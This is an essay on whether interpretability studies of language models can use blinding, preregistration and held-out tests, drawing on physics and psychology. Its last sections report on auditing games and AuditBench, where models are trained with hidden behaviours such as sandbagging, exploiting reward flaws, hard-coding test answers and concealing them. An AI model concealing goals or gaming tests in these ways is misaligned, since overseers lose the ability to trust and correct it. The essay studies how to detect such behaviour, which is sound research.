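A kaon decays into a muon and an electron at some rate, possibly zero, regardless of what physicists believe. A drug trial also measures a definite quantity, the size of the drug's effect, without explaining how the drug works. A researcher studying GPT-2 small is trying to explain how the model works, and several incompatible explanations may fit her evidence equally well.

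*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this problem using the statistical concept of identifiability. Suppose θ stands for a possible explanation and P(θ) for the data that it predicts. The explanation is identifiable if different explanations always predict different data:

if θ ≠ θ′, then P(θ) ≠ P(θ′).

If two explanations predict the same data, no amount of data can show which is right.

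Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Both procedures give the same output for all four possible inputs, so testing the network's outputs can't distinguish them.

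Researchers look inside networks partly to settle such questions, since the two procedures have different intermediate steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this often fails because a large network can contain several routes to the same answer. It also cites earlier work by its lead researcher, Maxime Méloux, in which exhaustive searches of toy networks found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights.

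One common safeguard doesn't solve this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of minimality, which requires that removing any component from a circuit make it worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. Suppose that heads A and B can each supply the name "Mary" without the other. A circuit that contains only one of them passes the test, although it is incomplete. The complete circuit, which contains both, fails because removing either head makes no difference.

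Blinding would not help here. It could keep the researcher from choosing A because she expected A, but she would not learn from it that B exists. Her circuit would still pass the test when the key holder revealed the results, and so would the circuit of another researcher who had chosen B.

Lan and colleagues give a real example of conflicting explanations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same mechanism in a neural network and reached contradictory conclusions about how it worked, though both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues put the two accounts into one framework and concluded that both were partly right, and that nobody could compare them directly because the experiments used different methods.

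This case is mildly encouraging, because it suggests there was something to find and that a third team got closer to it. But blinding would probably not have prevented the conflict. Lan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the teams' methods, which would probably have produced the same two answers if applied blind.

Researchers can test whether a question has a stable answer by giving it to several independent analysts. The Many-Analysts Religion Project did this with two questions about religion and well-being, using survey data from 10,535 people in 24 countries. *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, by Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, reports that 120 teams completed the project. The first question was whether religious people report higher well-being. The organisers could extract comparable estimates from 99 teams, and all 99 estimates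 were positive, with intervals that excluded zero. The teams analysed the data in many different ways, and only eight of these estimates, with their intervals, matched another team's.

The second question was whether the relation is stronger in countries where people consider religion normal and desirable. Only 65% of the teams with comparable estimates found an effect whose interval excluded zero. The same analysts, using the same data, therefore agreed much less on this question than on the first.

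Mahale's circuit analyses of GPT-2 small, by contrast, usually disagreed with each other. The comparison is rough, because Mahale varied the analysis by program and compared verbal conclusions, while the religion project compared numbers. But it suggests some questions about circuits are not yet precise enough for blinding to be worthwhile.

One solution is to ask narrower questions, as researchers do in drug trials. The researcher could ask whether GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" on a given set of prompts after she deletes five named heads. That question has a definite answer, even if three explanations of the heads predict it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view, and judges explanations by how well they let people predict and control a system. But a correct prediction doesn't show which of the three explanations is true, and they might differ on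 prompts that nobody has tried.

### Held out but not blind

The researcher tested her circuit on 100 prompts that she had not used to find it. Held-out data like this is a standard safeguard in machine learning, and it protects against one problem. If she had tried hundreds of circuits on the first 200 prompts and kept the best, part of its success might have been luck that would not carry over to the other 100.

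But she wrote all 300 prompts, and in every one the correct answer is the name that comes first. Her explanation is that the circuit finds the name that appears only once, but a circuit that simply copied the first name would also get every prompt right. A random split can't distinguish the two, because the correct name comes first in both parts. If a colleague had written "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", her explanation would have predicted "Mary" and the copying explanation "John".

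Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) note in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that held-out testing estimates how well a model does on new examples of the same kind. It gives little evidence about how well the model does on other kinds. If the researcher's claim is about how GPT-2 small handles names, 100 more copies of her own sentence are a weak test of it.

Splitting the prompts also does not blind the researcher. Blinding withholds information from a person, whereas the split only keeps some prompts out of the search. She already knows what the 100 test prompts look like and which answers her explanation predicts for them. A doctor would be in a similar position if he wrote the treatment assignments, sealed them in envelopes and then enrolled the patients himself, because he would still know the assignments and they could sway his decisions.

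Self-written prompts can still be useful. *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, a blog post, describes an attention head that seemed to handle quotation marks. When the head attended to a quotation mark, it made another one more likely, so the author guessed it had learned that quotation marks come in pairs. A few handwritten sentences showed that this was wrong. The head attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the current character, which makes it an induction head, a common and well-studied type. The author called the tests suggestive rather than conclusive because there were so few.

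Such prompts are better at refuting a label than at confirming it. A prompt that contradicts the label is evidence against it, whoever wrote the prompt. But an author who believes the label may stop writing prompts once several have supported it, just as a physicist may stop looking for bugs once the answer agrees with theory.

### A label that passes one test and fails another

Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model released for research, is a useful example. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so this is the seventh head in the third layer. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, an attention head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 100%. A previous-token head gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one.

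Suppose a researcher labels head 2.6 a previous-token head because it attends mostly to the previous token in ten short sentences she wrote. A colleague then chooses 150 ordinary texts without showing them to her. The head gives most of its attention to the previous token in only 63 of them, or 42%. These numbers are made up for illustration.

With 150 texts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true share in texts of this kind is probably between 34% and 50%. If her ten sentences had been like the colleague's texts, the chance that all ten would show the pattern would be 0.42^10, or about one in 6,000. So her sentences were unusual, perhaps because they were short and left the head few other tokens to attend to. Holding out five of them as a test set would not have revealed this.

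It may seem that the label is wrong, but that depends on how the researcher defined it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a previous-token head as one that, on average, places the majority of its attention on the previous token. Suppose that head 2.6 gives the previous token 95% of its attention in the 63 texts and 25% in the other 87. Its average is

(63 × 0.95 + 87 × 0.25)/150 ≈ 0.54,

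so it qualifies as a previous-token head, although it behaves like one in fewer than half the texts. A researcher who had already seen both numbers could choose the one that supported her label, and neither choice would look unreasonable.

Other definitions of a previous-token head are possible. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) averages the share of attention that goes to the previous token in each sentence, because this measure requires no arbitrary assumption about how much attention to expect by chance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measures how selective a head is for the previous token. In Pythia-160M, it finds one extreme case, head 2 in layer 3. It also ranks the model's heads by a separate measure and classifies nine of the top 30 as previous-token heads. Someone looking for a single previous-token head in this model might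 therefore pick a different head from someone who would accept any head of that type.

The choice of texts does not always matter. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* measured the attention heads of four sizes of Pythia model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and found that the heads behaved very consistently across the stories. This is good evidence that a label based on one story would also fit another, but weaker evidence that it would fit computer code, lists or legal documents.

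The colleague's check in the example met more of the conditions than the random split did. Someone else chose the texts, and the researcher could not have tuned her label to them. If she had also written down her definition beforehand, she would have had to accept whichever result it gave, 42% or 54%.

### A box that anyone can open

The check still has a weakness. Before the colleague ran it, the researcher could have run the model on ordinary texts he had downloaded and learned roughly what result to expect.

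Physicists in a kaon search can keep the box closed because each event happened once and they recorded it once. A neural network can be rerun at any time, and it normally computes the same activations for the same prompt. A researcher who has the model and the prompts can therefore recreate in seconds a file of results that a colleague has hidden from her.

Physicists could cheat too, but a physicist who looks at the hidden data early knows she is breaking a rule. An interpretability researcher routinely runs the model on new prompts, so she may accidentally unblind herself while fixing a bug or making a graph. An honour code would have to forbid many of the things she does every day.

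The colleague can hide the prompts from the analyst instead of the results. But if the analyst knows that the test will be about names in GPT-2 small, she can write similar prompts and predict the outcome fairly accurately. This is functional unblinding, as in the MDMA trial. Prior knowledge has the same effect. She may have read a published account of the circuit, and an AI system doing the analysis may have memorised one.

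Hidden prompts still offer some protection. They work like prescaling, in which physicists develop their analysis on a small part of the data. The researcher can't fit her circuit to the quirks of prompts she has never seen, so a good score on them is not just luck. But she can still learn the approximate answer in advance, and if two explanations fit her own prompts equally well, she can choose the one she prefers.

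In the usual machine learning competition, as Hofman and colleagues describe it, the organiser publishes data for developing models and keeps the correct answers for the test examples secret. Entrants submit predictions and receive a score. This blinds entrants because the answers are facts about the world, such as which patients recovered, that they can't generate themselves. If the question is how a publicly available model behaves, everyone who has the model can generate the answers.

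An interpretability researcher can replace a spoiled test more easily than a physicist can. If E871's team had looked into its box too early, it would have needed a new set of kaon decays. A researcher who has accidentally seen her test prompts can get 150 new texts from a colleague the same day. Seeing the prompts early therefore does less harm, provided that she admits it and somebody else chooses the replacements.

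### Three ways to fix the rules

Researchers have three main ways to settle an analysis before the result can influence it. In preregistration, they file a dated analysis plan before they analyse the data. With held-out data, they develop the analysis on one part of the data and use the rest only once, at the end. In scrambled-label analysis, they develop it on data with shuffled outcomes.

*Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) explains scrambling in psychology. A data manager, who holds the key, shuffles the outcomes to remove any relation to the treatment. The analyst can still see how many people failed a comprehension question, whether any values are implausible and how the outcomes are distributed. Once she has written and registered the complete analysis, the data manager gives her the real data. Shuffling keeps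 the overall distribution of outcomes intact, whereas adding random noise would change it.

A circuit study could use blinding. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, a colleague could measure how much each head affects the model's answer, then shuffle the heads' names before showing a researcher the results. The researcher might see three large effects and 141 small ones, and choose how large an effect must be to count without knowing whether the three heads were in the late layers, where she expected to find them. Her colleague would then restore the names.

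Even with the names scrambled, the researcher could see how many heads passed each threshold and choose the threshold that gave a circuit of the size she expected. She could also repeat the measurements with the real names, so she would have to agree not to.

Scrambled labels can also serve as a control, a use that is easy to confuse with blinding. Lan and colleagues recommend running an interpretability method on scrambled labels or random models to check that it does not find anything there, which measures false alarms. In analysis blinding, the researcher uses scrambled data to make decisions without seeing the result.

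Held-out data may still leave a researcher free to choose what to measure. Hofman and colleagues give an example from research on how widely people share social media posts. Researchers who predict whether a post will receive at least ten re-posts can be right nearly 100% of the time, because very few posts receive that many. If they predict the number of re-posts instead, their model explains only about 35% of the variation. Both results would hold on held-out data, so a held-out test can't stop a researcher from trying both measures and publishing the more impressive result. Preregistration can, if the plan names the measure. Such a plan would also have settled whether head 2.6 should be judged by 42% or 54%.

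Researchers may not follow the rules they set. Hofman and colleagues interviewed six PhD students who did machine learning research, after each had spent part of a 90-minute session on a practice problem, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Beforehand, the students had received a version of the data with the outcomes shuffled. They filled in one form before training a model and another before testing it, to commit themselves to their choices. Several needed reminders to make a definite commitment, and one considered registering two different versions of the problem.

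Hofman and colleagues then asked what the students would do if their model did worse on the test data than they had expected. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example to try a smaller model or other combinations of survey questions. Two of these three thought they should be able to keep updating their preregistration. Nearly all the students valued the procedure, so their answers suggest that they misunderstood it rather than rejected it.

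This is a very small study of students at one university, and it recorded what they said they would do. But it shows why a separate key holder matters. If a colleague keeps the test data and runs the final analysis only once, a student can't go back to the data, even if she doesn't understand why she shouldn't.

The Many-Analysts Religion Project provides better evidence about how often teams depart from their plans. Its organisers randomly assigned 61 teams to preregister their analyses and 59 to develop them on scrambled data. They shuffled the well-being scores within each country, so the blinded teams could still see each country's real average score. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers estimate that a team had a 38% chance of departing from its plan if it preregistered and a 20% chance if it used blinding. Of the eleven teams that changed their rules for excluding data, ten had preregistered.

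*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) gives a Bayes factor of 71.4 for this result, so the data were about 71 times as likely if blinding reduced departures as if it made no difference. An earlier version gave 11.4, which is still strong evidence. Blinding probably reduced departures because the blinded teams had worked with almost the real data and had already seen the missing values and odd distributions that surprised the other teams.

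The organisers also expected blinding to save time, because the blinded teams would have written their analysis code by the time they received the real data. Instead, those teams reported more hours on average, about 33 against 24. The published abstract says both methods took about the same time, but the statistical test covered only whether blinding was quicker, and the evidence that blinding takes longer was inconclusive.

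The experiment shows that blinding lets researchers adapt to their data and still keep to a fixed plan. This should matter at least as much in interpretability, where researchers often do not know what their data will look like. The experiment did not measure bias, however, since a team may change its exclusion rules after seeing the data to correct a mistake, or follow a plan that was bad from the start. The teams also reported their own departures from their plans, and no group worked without either safeguard.

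Evidence that preregistration improves published results is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. They more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed. Each study's researchers chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, as blinded and unblinded trials do. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from preregistration alone.

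A plan is weaker still if the researcher could have seen the outcome before writing it. A drug trial's protocol is written before the patients are treated, so it clearly predates the outcome. Pythia-160M has existed for years, and the date on a plan doesn't show which prompts its author had already tried. On Hofman and colleagues' second form, researchers state whether they have accessed the test data in any way. For a study of a public model, it would be more useful to ask whether they had tried anything similar.

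Scrambling could also help with disputes between researchers. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen took part in a project that repeated published social-science experiments. The original researchers raised concerns about data quality and coding errors after they had seen the new results, some of which didn't support their findings. By then, both sides knew which answer the concerns favoured. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest showing the original researchers scrambled data and the finished analysis code first. Researchers who disagree about a circuit could criticise each other's analyses in the same way, before either side knows whose view the results support.

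### Is it too early for rules?

Some researchers may object that interpretability is still exploratory. To hide a signal box, physicists must know where the signal would appear and what it would look like. Interpretability researchers are often trying to find out what kinds of things a network contains. The author who studied the "quotation" head discovered that it was an induction head by looking freely at the model and following up a surprise. A fixed plan to test the quotation idea would have shown only that it was wrong.

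Lan and colleagues accept much of this. They think it was good for the field to start without rigid rules, and that researchers still don't agree on what counts as good practice. But they argue that the field now has enough experience to start developing standards. They propose minimal guidelines that researchers would revise as they learned more, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

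Exploration and testing are different activities, and a study can do both. A researcher can look at a model freely, form an idea, and then ask a colleague to test it on new texts with a measure that she has written down. Physicists do something similar when they examine a small sample of data openly before fixing their analysis. The extra step takes much less effort for interpretability researchers because they can get new data so easily.

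Not every study should have to be blind. Many useful papers report only a curious pattern, and requiring a written plan first would lead to vague plans or fewer papers. But a paper should not call head 2.6 a previous-token head based only on ten sentences written by the person who proposed that label. It could instead present the label as a hypothesis and report how many prompts its author tried and which ones failed.

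## Interpreting a feature or predicting a behaviour with the outcome withheld

Anyone who has a neural network can rerun it, so hiding saved results from a researcher achieves little. Two groups found ways to withhold an outcome anyway. One group worked out what features stood for before reading any of the texts that activate them. The other asked AI agents to predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, but gave them no way to test the edit.

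### Interpreting a feature without its texts

If a researcher first sees that a feature's top activating texts are full of academic citations, she will easily find connections that fit citations when she looks at how the network computes the feature, and she may ignore the rest. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, reversed the order. They drew features at random from a transcoder trained on the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. For each feature, they formed a hypothesis from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and from circuits, and only then read the texts. Drawing at random kept them from choosing features that looked easy.

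Transcoders make this possible because each feature looks for one direction in the activations entering a layer and adds another direction to the activations leaving it. The direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is therefore a product of two numbers:

effect of i on j = (activation of i on this text) × (match between the direction i adds and the direction j looks for).

The match is the same for every text. If it is 0.4, i adds 2 to the input of j on a text where i has an activation of 5, and nothing on a text where i is inactive. Researchers can therefore list, without looking at any text, the earlier features that would activate j. For a feature in the first layer, they can also calculate which tokens in the model's vocabulary would activate it most. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list the feature's de-embedding.

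They followed three rules in these blind case studies:

1. They could not see the words of any text, and referred to texts and positions only by number.
2. They could run the model on the hidden texts and use the resulting activations and circuits.
3. They could use anything that does not depend on a particular text, including de-embeddings.

Their main example is feature 355. They took a text that strongly activated it and traced which earlier features had contributed. At the position where feature 355 was active, much of the contribution came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were forms of the semicolon. Contributions from earlier positions came from a feature for years such as 1973, one connected to surnames, and one for an opening bracket. The text therefore seemed to contain a bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order. They guessed that feature 355 is active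 on semicolons in citations that list several sources inside one pair of brackets. They then read the texts and found that the guess was right.

First-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, so a researcher who sees which of them are active at each position and looks up their de-embeddings can reconstruct much of the hidden text. This is functional unblinding, because she learns what was withheld without breaking any rule. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore added a restricted version of the study, which also forbade any information about what the first-layer features did on particular texts. In the study of feature 355, which was not restricted, they inferred the semicolon, the year and the bracket from first-layer features. The circuit still showed which tokens mattered, which a list of reconstructed words would not, but this is weaker evidence than a restricted study would have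 provided.

Dunefsky and colleagues list nine case studies in a table, two ordinary and seven restricted, though the main text refers in one place to eight. They counted five as successes, two as "mostly a success" and two as failures. A random feature could stand for almost anything, so five correct hypotheses are far more than guessing would produce. But nine studies are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could be anywhere from about 21% to 86% if only the five clear successes count, and from about 40% to 97% if the two partial ones count too.

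The researchers also graded their own hypotheses, and "mostly" leaves room for judgement. Their hypothesis for feature 479 fitted the texts on which the feature was most active but failed on texts where it was weakly active, so someone who read only the most active texts would have recorded a success. A blinded assessor could have made the grading stricter. For example, a colleague could have tried to match the nine hypotheses to their nine sets of texts after both had been shuffled. Random guessing would give one correct match on average.

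Dunefsky and colleagues name no outside key holder, so they enforced the rules on themselves. They published the notebooks they used for the studies, so readers can check the recorded steps but not whether anyone had looked at a text elsewhere. The analysts needed only numbers from the hidden texts, so a colleague could easily have run a program that held the texts and returned the permitted numbers. The program could also have logged every request, so that readers could see when the analysts first asked for the words.

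*Circuit Insights* (2025) later automated the interpretation of features from weights. Its method, WeightLens, describes transcoder features using their connections instead of the texts that activate them. On about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, its descriptions scored as well as or better than descriptions based on the strongest activating texts. But most of the features it could interpret respond to particular tokens, and it did worst in layer 12, where the majority of features depend heavily on context. Feature 355 also depends on context, since it ignores most semicolons, and Dunefsky and colleagues identified it partly by running the model on texts they could not read. A method that uses only weights avoids bias from the texts, but may miss features of this kind.

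### Scoring a description on unseen texts

The most common test of a feature's description also withholds an outcome, and researchers can apply it to thousands of features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a version that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. One language model reads up to ten of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. A second model receives the description and a mixed set of texts, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The description's detection score is the share of texts that the second model classifies correctly.

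This separates roles that a lone researcher usually combines. One model proposes the label, another applies it, and a program holds the answers. The second model cannot adjust the label to fit the exceptions the way the researcher in the earlier example did when she added "except elephant".

But the score depends heavily on which texts are chosen. Suppose again that a feature is active on words beginning with e, and that the first model reads news stories and labels it "politics and economics". If the test mixes sentences about the election and the economy with sentences about football and cooking, the second model will get nearly all of them right despite the wrong label. Sentences about parliament or inflation would expose the mistake, because they fit the label but contain no e-words. So would sentences about eggs, which activate the feature but don't fit the label.

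*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) deals with part of this problem by sampling from the whole range of a feature's activity, in a sorting test that needs no written description of the feature. The researchers show a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts that activate feature A and ten that activate feature B, then ask which feature one more excerpt belongs to. In one version, each feature's ten excerpts are those with the highest activations. In the other, the researchers sort all the stored excerpts by activation, divide them into ten equal groups and draw one from each. A feature such as 479, which seemed clear from its strongest texts but not from its weaker ones, should do better in the first version than in the second. Each set-up has 500 trials, so a judge that guessed would usually score between 46% and 54%.

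Even a high score on well-chosen texts can be misleading if the feature is rare, because false alarms can then far outnumber correct detections, as they can in a search for rare signals. If the second model correctly classifies 90% of the texts that activate the feature and 90% of those that don't, but only one text in 1,000 activates it, fewer than 1% of the texts the model flags will activate the feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* includes features active on as few as six tokens in ten million.

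These tests also do not show whether the model uses the feature. A description may perfectly predict when a feature is active without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict behaviour. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviours that nobody planted and edits the prompt to investigate their causes.

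In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, to explain a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Gemma's wrong answers were apparently based on the names rather than the arithmetic.

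CHIVE starts with 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of which come from real conversations with chatbots. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour it writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response misstates a function's range. That question stays fixed, much as a trial's protocol fixes its main outcome. An investigator agent tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses for each. A separate model then answers the fixed question for every response.

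Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and as false if it moved by at most 15, and they discarded everything in between. The gap makes random variation less likely to determine the label. If a behaviour has a true rate of 50%, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt will typically differ by about 13 points. A difference of 50 points is almost four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false labels are less reliable, because an edit that really moved the rate by 30 points would appear to move it by 15 or less about one time in nine. To catch unstable results, they had another agent repeat each edit and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up.

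The false claims are not easy to spot, because the investigator thought each of these edits might matter. In the randomNum case, the investigator also removed all the surrounding code, which made almost no difference.

A predictor agent then receives the original conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It sees how often the behaviour occurred with the original prompt, but not how often it occurred after the edit. The model that put the edits into words did not know the results either, so it could not give them away in its phrasing. Some predictor agents see only the conversation. Others can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

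- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each token the agent selects, with a short description of each.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The agent chooses a stretch of the conversation and asks a question about it.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at each selected token.

### Why the agents could read but not intervene

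The withheld outcome is what happens when someone edits the prompt and runs the model again. An agent that could edit the prompt would run the experiment and report the answer. Steering and activation patching would reveal almost as much, because an agent could overwrite the activations at the word max instead of renaming it in the prompt, and see whether the mistake disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues therefore let the agents read activations but not change anything.

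Restricting the agents' tools is a practical way to keep the outcome hidden when anyone could find it by running the model. A human analyst would have to promise not to run the model on an edited prompt, whereas the agents can only make the calls that the program allows. But the restriction also excludes the techniques that come closest to showing causes, such as steering. Someone who used steering in ordinary research would have more evidence than these agents did, so the results don't measure how useful steering is.

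Karvonen and colleagues also don't know the best score an agent could get without running the experiment, because some effects may be impossible to predict from the activations. So they compare the agent using each tool with the same agent reading only the conversation, which serves as a control.

### No gain from three tools

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that an agent gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the scores of three predictor agents on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

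| Predictor agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The result was the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

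Karvonen and colleagues found this surprising and tried hard to overturn it, but none of their attempts produced a gain. They allowed 2 or 10 tool calls instead of 5, and 16 or 64 tokens per call instead of 32. With Opus as the predictor, the change in score was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They repeated the test on all 4,433 claims, without the filters that removed vague explanations, unrepeatable edits and edits that changed several things at once. They also ran it on a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning before answering.

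This may be another case of asymmetric attention. If a tool had helped in the first test, the researchers might not have run so many further tests to make the gain disappear. Here, though, the extra tests gave the tools more chances to help, which makes the reported failure more convincing. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools to assess its own models, so they had little reason to hope that the tools would fail.

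The agents changed their final answer on between 8% and 16% of claims, depending on the tool, but the changes hurt about as often as they helped. With the natural-language autoencoder, more than 80% of the changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

In one conversation where the tool helped, a user wanted a small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that cannot generate text. The agent had to judge the claim that explicitly asking for replies in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions of Gemma's activations contained no sign that it distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. The agent reasoned that the request would not help and correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25.

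In another conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. Without descriptions of Gemma's activations, the agent leaned towards the right answer, giving a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would matter. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had come up with a famous example by itself and lowered the probability to 0.32.

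These cases suggest that the tools' outputs add little to what the agent can learn from the conversation. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 claims where the edit had an effect. A second judge, which did not know which claims were true, looked for weaker clues in the descriptions and found at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the agent's prediction from the conversation raised the score by only 0.001. AI models made these judgements, so Karvonen and colleagues treat them as a diagnosis and not as a firm explanation.

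### How far the result reaches

CHIVE's questions resemble the ones people ask of interpretability tools, but each can be answered by running the model, without such a tool. The tools matter most when no such experiment exists, for example when a researcher wants to know whether a model behaved well because it had privately recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues think that failing on checkable questions is a bad sign for uncheckable ones, but they point to several differences between the two.

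Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation inside the model. The tools did help in auditing games, where other researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. All three tools read activations, but the relation between a cause and its effect may be visible only in the weights or in circuits, the kind of evidence Dunefsky and colleagues used, or it may be present in the activations in a form that current tools cannot extract.

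An agent can predict a model's behaviour well without knowing anything about what happens inside it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and it came within 0.03 of Opus's score. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so Qwen does not seem to have relied on privileged access to its own workings. A good prediction score can therefore reflect general knowledge of how language models behave as well as insight into a particular one, and only the comparison with an agent that reads the conversation can separate the two.

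Karvonen and colleagues write in a post that most interpretability case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that describe its models' abilities and risks, do not show what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone. They examined four published examples in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without the cause, and asked for five guesses. For each model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

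This makes it hard to tell what the tool added, although its suggestions may still be right and confirming a guess is useful. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that researchers report separately what the conversation already shows and what only the tool revealed. An investigator could do this by writing down her guesses from the conversation before she looks at any activations.

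## Planted behaviours in language models as blind injections

Karvonen and colleagues could score their agents because they had run every edited prompt and knew what happened. For some of the most important questions about a language model, nobody knows the answer in advance. If a model had picked up a hidden goal during training, an investigator might find it, miss it or report one that doesn't exist, and nobody could tell which had happened.

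Researchers can test interpretability methods on a model with a planted property. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular property, such as a bias towards one country, and keeps that property secret. Another group examines the model and reports what it finds, and the first group checks the report against the property it planted. Researchers often call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

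The investigators can run the model as often as they like and the answer stays hidden, because the answer is a description of what someone trained the model to do.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, summarise two games from 2025 with human investigators. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that investigate instead. An agent can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat the game as often as their budget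 allows.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to each act as a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost every response. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expect.

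The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which someone had observed the behaviour. Asking many of the resulting models about their behaviour was enough to reveal it, which would have made the game too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to disclose it, using two methods, one more effective than the other. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging disclosure gave 56 models. In 50 test scenarios for each model, all 56 showed their planted behaviour more often than the unmodified Llama did.

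The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten predictions. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared these with the true description and counted the run as a success if any of them matched. In each set-up, the agent investigated every model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs.

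The judge received the true behaviour and the predictions but was not told which tool the investigator had used. This is a form of blinded outcome assessment, since the judge could not favour a tool that the researchers hoped would work.

### What the investigator found

The table shows success rates averaged over all 56 models.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
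| Text completion, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Imitated user messages, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replies started for the model, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
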